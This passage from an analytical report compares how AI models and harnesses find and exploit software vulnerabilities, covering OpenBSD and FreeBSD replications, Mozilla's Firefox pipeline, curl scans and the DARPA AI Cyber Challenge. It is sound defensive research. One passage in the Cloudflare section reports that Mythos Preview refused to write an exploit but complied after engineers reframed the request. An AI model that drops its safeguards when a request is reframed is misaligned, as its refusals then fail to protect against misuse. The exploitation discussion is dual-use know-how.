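| Vidoc Security, file in pieces | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The Semgrep rows count FreeBSD runs that reported the right function as the main finding and explained at least part of the mechanism, and OpenBSD runs that found all three steps.

On the OpenBSD bug, Opus 4.6 succeeded in none of eight runs with Semgrep's harness and in all three with Vidoc Security's. If the harness made no difference, the chance of all three successes falling in Vidoc Security's runs would be 1 in 165. Vidoc Security accepts any equivalent root cause, which may be a looser standard than Semgrep's three steps. But grading alone can't explain the gap, because the right function never appeared in Opus 4.6's output in Semgrep's whole-file runs.

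The model mattered too. In Vidoc Security's harness, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD bug in all three of its runs, and GPT-5.4 found it in none of its three. The sample is small, but the result is evidence against the idea that any good model will do once the harness is right. Both models got only partial results on two other bugs from Anthropic's announcement, one in the video library FFmpeg and one in the encryption library wolfSSL. Vidoc Security sells a product for running such workflows. It doesn't report how many false alarms came from the agents reviewing the other pieces.

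Semgrep's zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that finds a bug in one run out of ten has a 43% chance of missing it eight times in a row. Such a model could still be useful in a search. On the other hand, Anthropic spread its thousand OpenBSD runs over many files, so Mythos may have had only a few attempts at the file with this bug.

### What a location is worth

In the Semgrep and Vidoc Security tests, a person had already chosen the file. Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues (2026), in *ULYSSES*, measured what happens without that help. Their system, Ulysses, plans possible attacks on a web application, tries them in parallel and plans again from the results. A separate program confirms each success, for example by checking whether the agent has obtained a secret planted in a file. They ran Ulysses on 25 real applications with known vulnerabilities, keeping the model fixed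 and changing only the information it received:

| Information supplied | Applications exploited |
|---|---|
| Source code and the running application | 4 of 25 |
| The same, plus findings from Semgrep's scanner | 3 of 25 |
| The same, plus the affected component, type of weakness and intended effect | 10 of 25 |

If the information in the last row guarantees that Ulysses reaches the right code, recognition and exploitation together succeed 40% of the time. The overall success rate without that information is 16%, so Ulysses would reach the right code on its own in 0.16 / 0.40, or 40%, of applications. This estimate is probably too low, because knowing the type of weakness and the intended effect also helps with recognition and exploitation.

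Oke and colleagues made one run per application, so the rates are rough. If the four applications exploited without help are among the ten exploited with it, the extra information changed six results, all for the better. By chance alone, six changes would all go in the same direction about one time in 32. Oke and colleagues call localisation the main bottleneck and say that Ulysses reliably exploits a flaw once it has a location, but even then it failed on 15 of the 25 applications.

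The scanner's findings didn't help overall. In at least one application, they included the vulnerable line among other plausible warnings. Ulysses still had to work out which of the flagged code an attacker could reach, and a list like that is much less useful than a single location.

Another way to reach the right code is to read all of it. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which Eddie Zhang used a then-unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a web application for managing network addresses. According to the flaw's public record, MITRE's *PHPIPAM Authenticated LFI* (2026), it lets users with access to the programming interface run arbitrary PHP files on the server. Semgrep's scanner missed it, as did Strix, an autonomous agent, after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. The strongest commercial models found it inconsistently, but a model running on Zhang's own hardware found it every time,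 using a simple harness that went through the code file by file.

Almost every model recognised the flaw when the review reached the right file, so in this case the result depended on coverage. The full review took 120 million tokens, twice as many as Strix used, and Zhang could afford them because running a local model costs little more than the electricity. PentesterLab does not report the number of runs or false alarms, and the test covers a single bug, though the harness later found an unknown flaw in another product, myVesta, within eight hours.

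Even a capable model may need a harness to make it search the whole codebase. Include Security's *Web App Pentesting in the AI Era* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, given a simple prompt, stopped early while straightforward vulnerabilities remained. A loop that prompted it about each file separately kept it searching.

### The cost of looking everywhere

When a harness shows a model every function, the model has thousands of chances to be wrong. After Fort published his results, a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability in the patched FreeBSD function. Fort then ran six models three times each on both the vulnerable and patched versions. All 18 runs on the vulnerable version found the flaw (100% sensitivity), but 12 of the 18 runs on the patched version raised a false alarm (33% specificity).

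Asking again would not have helped much, because three of the six models were wrong in all three runs, and a majority vote across runs would not have corrected them. The most common mistaken argument was that a negative length could pass the new check, but the length can't be negative in this code.

Suppose a codebase has 10,000 functions, one of them vulnerable, and a model raises false alarms at the same rate. It would produce 9,999 × 12/18, or about 6,666, false reports along with the real one. At $50 per report, the lowest checking cost that Pesoli and colleagues assume, reviewing them all would cost about $333,000. Much lower rates still leave a lot of work:

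| False alarms per safe function | False reports | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 6,666 | 0.015% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% |

The top row exaggerates the problem, because a patched function is harder to judge than typical safe code. It differs from the vulnerable version by one check and still copies data from the network into a small block of memory, while many functions do nothing so risky. Fort also suspects that his prompt encouraged the models to report something. The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on the model. GPT-OSS-120b raised no false alarms in three runs, but a model that wrongly flags such functions half the time would do the same one time in eight.

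Fort, in *System Over Model*, tested a harness meant to reduce the noise. His scanner sends each file through three stages. A cheap model first writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters, then looks for bugs, and then reviews each finding several times while searching the rest of the code for evidence. Nobody tells it which function to examine. Three models appear in both of Fort's tests (each figure is out of three runs):

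| Model | Single call, flaw found | Single call, patched code flagged | Scanner, flaw found | Scanner, patched code flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

GPT-OSS-20B benefits most from the scanner. With a single call, it gives the same verdict on both versions, which is uninformative, but in the scanner its verdicts distinguish them in most runs. Across the three models, false alarms fall from four to one and detections fall from nine to six. The scanner also had a harder task because it received the whole 1,653-line file and no hints. The table counts only mistaken reports of this particular flaw as false alarms, not other mistaken reports about the same file.

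Fort then scanned FreeBSD's entire kernel source, about 35,000 files, with the small model gpt-5.4-nano. Hundreds of findings survived triage, fewer than three per 100 files, which suggests that most code is much easier to judge than the patched function. He had the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings checked more closely. Several were real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old whose severity FreeBSD's security team was still assessing. In total, his scans and tests cost under $100 in model fees.

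clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* reports a noisier rerun on riskier code. The rerun used the same scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 files that handle remote requests, including the vulnerable one. With Gemma 4 31B, 30 findings survived triage, but only one was a real defect, an unrelated deadlock in which a program waits forever for itself. The known flaw was not among them because Gemma had hallucinated a length check.

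Neither model reported the flaw in its first run, but this turned out to be bad luck. Gemma found it in all 17 further scans of the vulnerable file. GPT-OSS-20B had recognised the flaw in its first run, but the finding was rejected in triage, where one of three reviews rated it valid and two were uncertain. When the researcher repeated the triage 14 times, the finding passed 11 times.

Adding a stage that checks whether an attacker can reach the code cut Gemma's 30 findings to 5. When the researcher fed in the known flaw separately, the stage kept it in all five trials. But clearbluejar describes the five remaining findings as reachable code with adequate limits, so the stage apparently discarded the one real defect in the original list.

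A second model told to disprove findings can also leave many false ones in place. PentesterLab describes a bug-hunting system, built by Joseph Thacker and a colleague, in which such a model reduced the share of false findings from about 80% to about 60%. If it kept every real finding, it removed about 50 of every 80 false ones.

An oracle does much better where one exists. On a standard set of test programs, only 42% of the exploits that Ulysses's agents judged successful were real, compared with 19% for a simpler agent. Accepting only exploits that the separate program confirmed removed these false positives. Fort's scanner never runs the code, although AddressSanitizer could confirm many of the memory errors the scanner looks for.

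### Bugs that no model had read about

Once a bug is public, later models may be trained on descriptions of it, in which case their success reflects memory as much as skill. Carlini and colleagues give this as a reason for testing Mythos on unknown bugs. The first replications mostly avoid this problem because the companies ran them soon after the announcement, on models that already existed. The training data of a newer model probably includes detailed explanations of both bugs, so repeating Fort's test with it would show very little.

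Oke and colleagues used vulnerabilities disclosed after their models' training data ended, though the models may have seen the applications' source code. Zhang's phpIPAM flaw had no public description when he ran his test.

The designer of a harness can also know the answer beforehand. Fort built his scanner after Anthropic had described the FreeBSD flaw, and he tuned its prompts to memory errors, the class that includes that flaw. He also tested the models on 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE had found in OpenSSL. They reliably found only a handful, and he reports in detail only the one they found most reliably.

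Niels Provos looked for both unknown bugs and a known one, the OpenBSD SACK bug, which he had introduced himself when he added the SACK code in 1998. *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* describes his harness. One agent reads a running journal of the investigation, but never the code, and decides which specialist agent to start next. Each agent begins with an empty context window and picks up the work from files on disk.

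Provos pointed an early version at the old SACK code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the analysis. It identified the bug but did not produce a working demonstration. He then moved to Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and, with some manual steering, got it to write a small fuzzer for that one function. The fuzzer narrowed the trigger to two sequence numbers out of 4.3 billion, and a further test crashed a live OpenBSD system. This shows that publicly available models could recognise and confirm the bug once a person had chosen the code and helped with the method, but not that they would have found it in a search of the whole system.

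Provos's later results avoid that objection. After he improved the harness, it found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. One run used the open-weight model GLM 5.1 and found an 18-year-old flaw in how a library allocates memory. He kept the same harness for that run but changed both the model and the target, so the result can't be used to compare GLM 5.1 with Opus. He hasn't named the projects because maintainers are still preparing fixes, and he doesn't report how many investigations found nothing.

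The model still limited what the harness could do. A smaller version of Qwen 3.5 couldn't run the workflow at all, and Provos writes that the quality of the model determines how much a harness can get out of it. GLM 5.1 used an average of 27 million tokens per investigation, compared with roughly 10 million for Opus or Sonnet.

### The system or the hint

Fort's main reply to his critics is that a good harness supplies the context he supplied by hand. A harness that shows a model every function in turn must eventually show it the vulnerable one, so he gave the model only what the harness could have provided. Anthropic's harness does part of this by starting each agent on a different file. Fort's scanner and Zhang's file-by-file review both support his argument, since each found its bug without being told which function to examine.

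Semgrep objects that confirming a known bug is far easier than discovering it. A harness can show a model every function, but it can't identify which one needs a hint about wraparound. It could prompt the model to check every function for wraparound and dozens of other possible mistakes, but each extra check is another chance for a false alarm.

The case for the system is strong for the FreeBSD overflow but weaker for the OpenBSD bug. Small models found the FreeBSD overflow in a whole file, using context that the harness had generated. They have no comparable success on the OpenBSD bug. GPT-OSS-120b found it once when given the function and a hint, and *System Over Model* reports no result for it. The success without a hint came from Opus 4.6 in Vidoc Security's test. Opus 4.6 was one of the strongest models publicly available at the time, and its success depended on a harness that divided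 the file.

The choice of test cases also favours the cheaper models. All the tests use bugs from the small set that Anthropic had disclosed, and most of the successes were on the easier of the two bugs.

The harness may also matter less than it used to. PentesterLab reported in August 2026 that the company Winfunc had found six vulnerabilities in the web server NGINX with open models while removing instructions from its harness. Earlier models had needed detailed guidance on tracing data and checking reachability, but newer ones could do more of that themselves. Winfunc's harness still assigns jobs, removes duplicates and validates findings, so the company mainly removed help with recognising flaws.

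### Finding a bug and exploiting it

These replications mostly stop once a model has found the bug, but Anthropic's strongest claims concern exploits. In Fort's test, seven models correctly explained how an attacker could use the FreeBSD overflow, after he had told them which of the system's defences were missing. He then asked them how to carry out an attack that needed over 1,000 bytes when the overflow provided only about 304. Mythos had solved this problem by splitting the attack across several requests, which none of the models proposed. DeepSeek R1 suggested a different attack that would need only about 160 bytes, but nobody ran it. Vidoc Security did not attempt an exploit either.

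Anthropic's tests come closer to changing only the model. Carlini and colleagues describe one run from each of roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source projects. They graded each crash by how much control it gives an attacker. Opus 4.6 produced about 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest grades, and Mythos produced 595, a little over twice as many. Mythos also produced ten crashes in the top grade, which means complete control over what the program does next, while Opus 4.6 produced none. On Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

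Anthropic, which sells both models, compared them on equal numbers of runs rather than equal spending. Fort estimates that Mythos costs about five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. If both used similar numbers of tokens per run, the same money would buy about five times as many Opus runs. At the measured rate, Opus would then produce about ten Firefox exploits, still far fewer than Mythos's 181. Mythos apparently improved exploitation far more than crash-finding, and the replications barely test exploitation.

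Human help can close some of that gap. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that another research company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same FreeBSD flaw with human guidance, while Mythos needed no guidance after the initial request.

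## What production bug-finding pipelines show when the model is upgraded

The companies that re-tested Anthropic's disclosed bugs had no access to Mythos Preview. Some organisations that did have access were already searching their own code with other models, so they could compare results before and after the upgrade. They were looking for unknown bugs in real codebases, but other things usually changed along with the model. The best-known case is Mozilla's Firefox browser.

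### From 22 bugs to 271

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April 2026, reports that a search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148, and that a first evaluation of an early version of Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 in Firefox 150. This difference does not by itself show that the new model is twelve times better at finding bugs.

Anthropic's staff ran the first search. According to Anthropic, it lasted two weeks, began with the JavaScript engine because that part can be analysed separately, and eventually covered nearly 6,000 C++ files. Three researchers checked the first bug by hand. By the time they had reported it, Opus 4.6 had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the program, and Mozilla asked them to send everything in bulk. Of their 112 reports, 22 counted as vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of those high severity.

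Mozilla then built its own harness, described in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. The harness sits on top of Mozilla's existing fuzzing system, so an agent can write a test case, run it and see whether Firefox fails. Engineers first used it with Opus 4.6 to look for sandbox escapes, flaws that let an attacker who controls the process displaying a web page break into the rest of the browser. Once the prompts worked well, the engineers spread the search over many virtual machines, each assigned one file, and added steps for removing duplicates, tracking bugs and releasing fixes. Mozilla started using Mythos Preview in this pipeline when it got access to the model.

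Mozilla attributes the improvement mainly to much more capable models and dramatically better techniques of its own for using them. It doesn't estimate how much each contributed. It says Opus 4.6, running in the new harness, had already found an "impressive amount" of previously unknown vulnerabilities, but gives no number.

### The 423 fixes of April 2026

Firefox received 20 to 30 security fixes in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in both February and March 2026, and 423 in April. In its breakdown of the April fixes, Mozilla says only that 111 of them split roughly into thirds, so the three figures of 37 below are approximate.

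| How the bug was found | Fixes in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in the same pipeline | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mythos Preview therefore accounts for about 308 fixes, or 73%. The other 115 fixes in April are still four to six times the total for a typical month of 2025. Other models in the pipeline and outside reporters each accounted for more fixes than Firefox used to receive in a month from all sources combined.

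The chart counts fixes by the month of release, so a bug that an agent found in March can appear in April's total. The height of the peak also depends partly on how fast people could write and review patches. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

### What else changed between the two searches

| | Search with Opus 4.6 | Search with Mythos Preview | Likely effect on the apparent gain |
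|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Anthropic's | Mozilla's, connected to its fuzzing system | Increases it |
| People | Anthropic researchers, with advice from Mozilla | Mozilla's engineers, who know the code | Increases it |
| Code searched | JavaScript engine first, then nearly 6,000 C++ files | Files chosen by human judgement and automated signals | Unclear |
| Spending on the search | Not published | Not published | Unclear |
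| Earlier searches | Fuzzing and human review | The same, plus searches with Opus 4.6 | Reduces it |

The last row works against Mythos Preview, because Opus 4.6 had already removed some of the easier bugs. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) describes a later search with the same problem. Mozilla had fixed hundreds of bugs by the time OpenAI's model was used in the autumn. GPT-6 Cyber found less than a third as many bugs as Mythos Preview, but it was searching much cleaner code, so comparing the two models by counts alone is misleading.

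Counting rules can have an even larger effect. Mozilla normally gives each outside report its own CVE ID but groups the bugs it finds itself. In Firefox 150, three CVE IDs covered 316 bugs Mozilla found internally, including the 271 from Mythos Preview. The 22 vulnerabilities Anthropic reported had 22 CVE IDs, so anyone counting IDs would conclude that the older model had found at least seven times as many vulnerabilities as Mythos Preview.

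Of the 271 bugs, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. High-severity finds rose from 14 to 180, a factor of 13, which is close to the overall factor of 12, so a shift toward less severe bugs doesn't explain the increase. Mozilla usually assigns a high rating based on symptoms such as a memory error caught by AddressSanitizer, and assumes that an attacker could exploit the bug with enough effort, so the rating does not mean that anyone has built an exploit.

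The totals also depend on how strictly people and programs filter the raw findings. In HieronymusBosch's Hacker News thread, *Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the commenter sfink vaguely recalled a raw count in the mid-thousands for Opus and Mythos, of which the 271 were a small, validated subset. If this one person's recollection is about right, a modest change in the filter could have moved the final count by dozens.

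### The missing baseline

Davi Ottenheimer, a security writer, objected that Mozilla had named two causes and then credited the result to one of them. In flyingpenguin's *Could Mozilla Security Hot Air Fill Mythos Sails?*, he points out that Mozilla published the Mythos figure but left the Opus 4.6 baseline blank. He wanted Mythos and existing tools run on the same code, with the shared and unique finds published. Setting out the figures as a crossed design shows the gap:

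| | Anthropic's search in February | Mozilla's later pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 22 | Not published |
| Mythos Preview | No published run | 271 |

The article is polemical, but this objection is correct. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) again credits a pipeline "powered by Claude Mythos" with finding hundreds of vulnerabilities but gives no figure for the older model.

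Ottenheimer's other arguments are weaker. He infers that the pipeline matters most because Mozilla writes that swapping models is trivial once the pipeline exists, but a part can be easy to replace and still make a large difference. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that he also ran his own test, which found eight vulnerabilities in two minutes for 75 cents. Two of them matched bugs that Mythos had found. These matches are evidence that a cheaper configuration can find some of the same bugs, but they don't show what share of the 271 it would find.

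Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla who co-wrote Mozilla's detailed account of the pipeline, reportedly splits the credit between model and harness "close to 50-50". That wording comes from the Lenny's Newsletter page for his interview with Claire Vo, *How Claude Mythos found a 15-year-old bug in Mozilla Firefox*. Grinstead knows the pipeline well, so his judgement deserves some weight, but neither he nor Mozilla has published a measurement to support it.

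It is not even clear what an equal split would mean here. Let x be the number of bugs Opus 4.6 would have found in Mozilla's pipeline under the same conditions as Mythos Preview. If the pipeline and the model each added half of the 249 extra bugs, with the pipeline upgraded first, then

x = 22 + 249/2 ≈ 147

If each instead multiplied the number of bugs by the same factor, that factor would be √(271/22), or about 3.5, and x would be about 77. Both results could fairly be called a 50-50 split, but the older model finds nearly twice as many bugs in one as in the other.

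The published figures are only weak evidence about x. Other models in the pipeline accounted for about 37 fixes in April. March had 30 to 50 more fixes than a typical month of 2025, and part of that increase probably came from the pipeline too. Other models therefore probably produced fewer than 100 of the fixes released by the end of April. However, Mozilla began with small experiments and received Mythos Preview soon afterwards, so Opus 4.6 may never have been run on the same scale. It might have found many more bugs with more runs.

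### A run that would settle it

Mozilla could fill the empty cell by running both models in its current pipeline on one snapshot of the source code from before either search, such as Firefox 147. Each model would get the same files and budget and run several times. Reviewers would judge the findings by one set of rules, without knowing which model produced them. Echo's three-model study, described by Mitchell, came close to this design because every model had the same framework, code version and validation process.

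The test could cover just a random tenth of the files that Mythos Preview searched, which should contain about 27 of its 271 bugs. If Opus 4.6 found 3 of those 27, the 95% interval for its share would be roughly 4% to 28%. If it found 14, the interval would be 34% to 69%. A test this small could therefore distinguish a model that finds a tenth of the bugs from one that finds half.

Reviewers would also have to count bugs that Opus 4.6 found and Mythos Preview missed. Mythos Preview found all 271 bugs, so if reviewers counted only those, Opus 4.6 could at best tie. Running Mythos Preview in Anthropic's February setup would complete the four combinations of model and setup and show how much the effect of each upgrade depends on the other.

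A fixed test of this kind already exists for exploitation. According to *Firefox 147*, a set of notes on the evaluation, each model receives 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 discovered, along with the crashes themselves, and works in a container with Firefox's JavaScript engine. Because every model starts from the same crashes, the test can compare how well models exploit bugs but not how well they find them.

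### Other models in Cloudflare's harness

Cloudflare ran other leading models through the same harness as Mythos Preview. According to Cloudflare, the other models found "a fair number" of the same underlying bugs, and their reasoning sometimes went further than the engineers expected. But they tended to stop after describing an interesting bug, without establishing whether an attacker could exploit it. Mythos Preview could combine several low-severity bugs into one serious exploit, then write and run code to prove that it worked.

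If this is right, a count of bugs would understate the value of the upgrade. Two models could find the same five minor bugs, but only one might show that an attacker could combine three of them to take over a server. Anthropic's tests showed a similar pattern, with a much larger improvement in exploits than in crashes.

The comparison is closer to a true model swap than the Firefox figures are, but Cloudflare gives no counts and says a clean comparison with earlier models is difficult. Its harnesses were also tailored to Mythos Preview, so the other models may have been at a disadvantage.

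Safeguards may account for part of the difference. Cloudflare's version of Mythos Preview lacked the additional safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into generally available models such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A model that describes a bug and then stops may be unable to build the exploit, or its safeguards may prevent it from trying. Even Mythos Preview sometimes refused. In one case, it confirmed several serious memory bugs but declined to write a demonstration exploit, then answered differently when the engineers reframed the request. Measuring what a model can do requires separating refusals from failures, though both matter to a defender choosing between available products.

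### One vulnerability in curl

The result was much less impressive for curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over the internet. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes the search in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to the model, but after delays somebody else ran the scan and sent Stenberg a report. It covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Three others were false positives about behaviour curl already documents, and the last was an ordinary bug.

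The report described about twenty bugs in all, with very few false positives. Stenberg still concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, because he saw no evidence that "this setup" found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools. Tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVE IDs.

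Stenberg acknowledges that those tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones. Curl is also much smaller than Firefox, which has tens of millions of lines. Firefox's 271 bugs work out to about 2.4 per 178,000 lines if it has 20 million lines, or 1.2 if it has 40 million, so one vulnerability in curl is not obviously out of line with the Firefox result. The comparison is rough because Mozilla searched selected files and counts vulnerabilities by its own rules.

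The harnesses also differed. In the curl scan, agents read files in parallel and the main session checked each candidate by rereading the source code. Mozilla's harness can test a suspicion by running the browser. Running curl might not have removed the three false positives, because a test can't show whether documented behaviour counts as a flaw. But a search that relies on reading may miss bugs that running the program would expose.

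Curl also had more vulnerabilities to find. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that an Anthropic scanning service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November 2026. Curl's maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Some of these flaws may have entered the code after May, and Stenberg doesn't know which model the service uses. The project had also raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so it might have confirmed more of the 45 under its old rules. The increase from one confirmed vulnerability to five is therefore no better a measure of model progress than the increase from 22 to 271.

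### What records can show that experiments cannot

Unlike a benchmark built from known bugs, production records can show how many unknown bugs remain in software that experts have tested for years, and whether its maintainers will consider them worth fixing. By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year from all sources, a large number for a project that had published 188 CVEs in its history up to May. Records can also show how much work follows a search. The 45 reports in November led to only five confirmed vulnerabilities, but 41 of the reports identified some kind of problem, and the maintainers often had to write the fixes themselves.

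Logs from real searches can also show which defences work. Mozilla had changed Firefox's design to block a type of sandbox escape that outside researchers had used. When its engineers read the harness logs, they found many attempts at this kind of escape, all stopped by the change. A score based only on successful finds would not have included these attempts.

Google has production and experimental results for the same two tools, but they compare a language-model system with a fuzzer rather than two models. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) examined six months of bug reports for Chrome's V8 engine. BigSleep, which uses a language model, found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37, with a 25% overlap. In dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was roughly 60%.

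Groß notes that the method behind the lower figure tends to underestimate overlap. One likely reason is that once Google fixes a bug found by one tool, the other can no longer find it. The production record is the better guide to what each tool contributed while both were running, but it is less useful than the experiment for estimating what Google would lose by switching one off. Even at 60% overlap, each approach finds many bugs the other misses, so Groß recommends using both.

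## Accounting for human steering in published discoveries

Human steering is harder to measure than the other inputs to a search because computers record so little of it. A log can list every token a model used without showing why someone picked one program over another or how many reports they threw away. At one extreme, nobody could touch the competing systems once they were running in the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, held by the US defence research agency DARPA. At the other extreme, *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Arizona State University worked alongside agents to find flaws in operating systems, firmware and web applications.

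### Where people enter a search

| Point of entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Choosing the target | DARPA's organisers picked the open-source projects for the final |
| Building and instrumenting it | The Arizona State team added Windows data types to its decompiler, which turns machine code back into readable code |
| Writing prompts | The team asked for each class of bug in each chosen module of XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems; Mozilla's engineers tuned prompts and selected files |
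| Giving hints | The team suggested which parts of a Windows driver to examine |
| Restarting or extending a run | DARPA's rules banned this |
| Filtering reports | The team sifted roughly 100 reports on web applications by hand |
| Completing the proof | An expert supplied a missing step in a Linux exploit; Provos steered Opus 4.6 towards a working test of the OpenBSD bug |
| Writing it up | A member of the team submitted the fix for the Linux flaw |

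People can supply the same knowledge before a run or during it. Expertise built into the harness beforehand also works on later targets, so it belongs to H in the formula for a search result. Help given during a run applies only to that run, so it belongs to S. A useful test is whether the person had already seen the target or the run's output. For example, an instruction to check all code for wraparound is part of the harness, but mentioning wraparound because the OpenBSD function contains it, as Fort did, is steering.

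Claims of autonomy usually cover only some of these points. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri et al., 2026) rates the autonomy of published results from A0 to A5. At A3, an agent plans and runs the whole task, but a person still prepares each target or steps in when the agent gets stuck. At A4, the agent completes the task on a given target without intervention, and at A5 it also chooses its own targets. A result keeps its level even if people check it afterwards. An A4 result can therefore depend heavily on people who chose a promising target and discarded the bad reports.

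### A final that nobody could steer

The AI Cyber Challenge asked teams to build systems that find and patch vulnerabilities in open-source C and Java programs. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes about 143 hours of unattended operation, with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits for each team. The runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), writes that human interaction was "strictly prohibited". According to *PatchIsland* (2026), teams lost access to their systems after deploying them, so nobody could restart one that broke down.

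DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the organisers' 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. They also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues later put that count at 25.

The organisers had narrowed the search before the "fully autonomous" systems began. They chose the projects and supplied working builds, along with the small wrapper programs that let a fuzzer feed in data. In 32 of the 48 scored challenges, they also supplied a recent code change and asked only for bugs it had introduced. Those challenges contained 30 of the 63 planted bugs, in changes of 163 to 1,407 lines. By comparison, the largest project, Wireshark, has 4.9 million lines, so the organisers had already done much of the work of locating nearly half the bugs.

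People had also done a great deal of work before the final. Each finalist received $2 million to spend a year improving its system, and Trail of Bits estimates that the systems took thousands of hours of research and engineering in total. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the technical report by the winning team, Team Atlanta, describes three unscored practice rounds and a separate development budget of $100,000 in cloud computing and $150,000 in model credits. Hours before the deadline, the team discovered that its system skipped patching for any file with "fuzz" in its path, and that the organisers had been putting "ossfuzz" in project names. The names in the final did not trigger the fault, but a person had found it while there was still time to fix it.

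If the finalists spent all of that money, preparation cost $14 million. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney puts spending during the final at $359,000, about a fortieth of that. The teams released their systems as open source, so later users can spread the cost of preparation over many searches.

DARPA's widely quoted average of $152 per successful task leaves out preparation and probably cloud computing. Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,400 successes, which seems too high because the seven teams' counts of vulnerabilities found add up to only 203, and each find could earn a handful of successes at most. Dividing the $82,000 the teams spent on models by $152 gives about 540, which is much more plausible.

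### What the teams credited

Team Atlanta, which won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4, credits robust engineering, several bug-finding systems built on different principles, traditional program analysis adapted to large codebases, and oracles that check each result. The fourth-placed team, FuzzingBrain, credits an approach that put the language model first, with 23 separate strategies. Both explanations are plausible, but each team is describing what set it apart, and neither compared its system with and without the features it credits.

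Zhang and colleagues, several of whom were on the winning team, attribute most of the gap in scores to stability. Trail of Bits and third-placed Theori largely stopped scoring partway through, probably because a Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another team's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. An engineer on duty could probably have cleared a disk or restarted a machine, so the final scores understate what the same systems could do with an operator. Published accounts seldom mention such restarts, though a few might add considerably to a result.

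Zhang and colleagues estimated what the models added by running an ordinary fuzzer on the same challenges in a laboratory. It found 34 of the 63 planted bugs. Six of the seven competing systems each found between 7 and 16 bugs that the fuzzer missed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to the language-model components. That inference is reasonable because few teams had made other major additions to their fuzzers. However, they did not do an ablation, since moving seven large systems to one platform would have been too expensive.

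Figures from inside the winning system look less favourable to the models. Team Atlanta's *Atlantis-Multilang (UniAFL)* breaks down the unique crash inputs from its most productive module. The plain fuzzer produced 48 of 74, and the components that relied on a language model produced 15. This count credits only the component that made the final input. Team Atlanta says the other components supplied new inputs when the plain fuzzer got stuck, so some of the 48 may have started from something a model wrote. Finding out how many would require running the module without those components.

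### Working alongside agents

Bajaj and colleagues used general-purpose models, mostly Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and report about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel. More than 20 of the bugs have received CVE IDs so far. The researchers describe one bug in detail, a flaw in the code that combines several network links into a single link. When the kernel broadcasts a packet, it sends a copy over every link except the last, where it sends the original and then frees the memory. If someone adds a link at the wrong moment, the kernel treats two links in turn as the last one and uses the packet again after freeing it.

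The agent found related functions in two distant parts of the code and had an existing fuzzer focus on them. When the fuzzer produced a crash, the agent worked out the cause and wrote a demonstration. It failed many times but finished within several hours, without manual effort.

The agent needed human help to exploit the bug. The kernel detected the second attempt to free the memory and killed the process, and the agent tried for two days to get around this without success. A human expert then saw that an unrelated module for scheduling network traffic could delay the second free. The researchers also explained which kind of memory object would fit the gap, and had given the agent a collection of public and private exploitation techniques beforehand. With that help the agent completed the exploit, which won $10,000 from Google. On the scale used by Lbath and colleagues, the diagnosis would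 count as A4 and the exploit as A3, so no single label describes the discovery.

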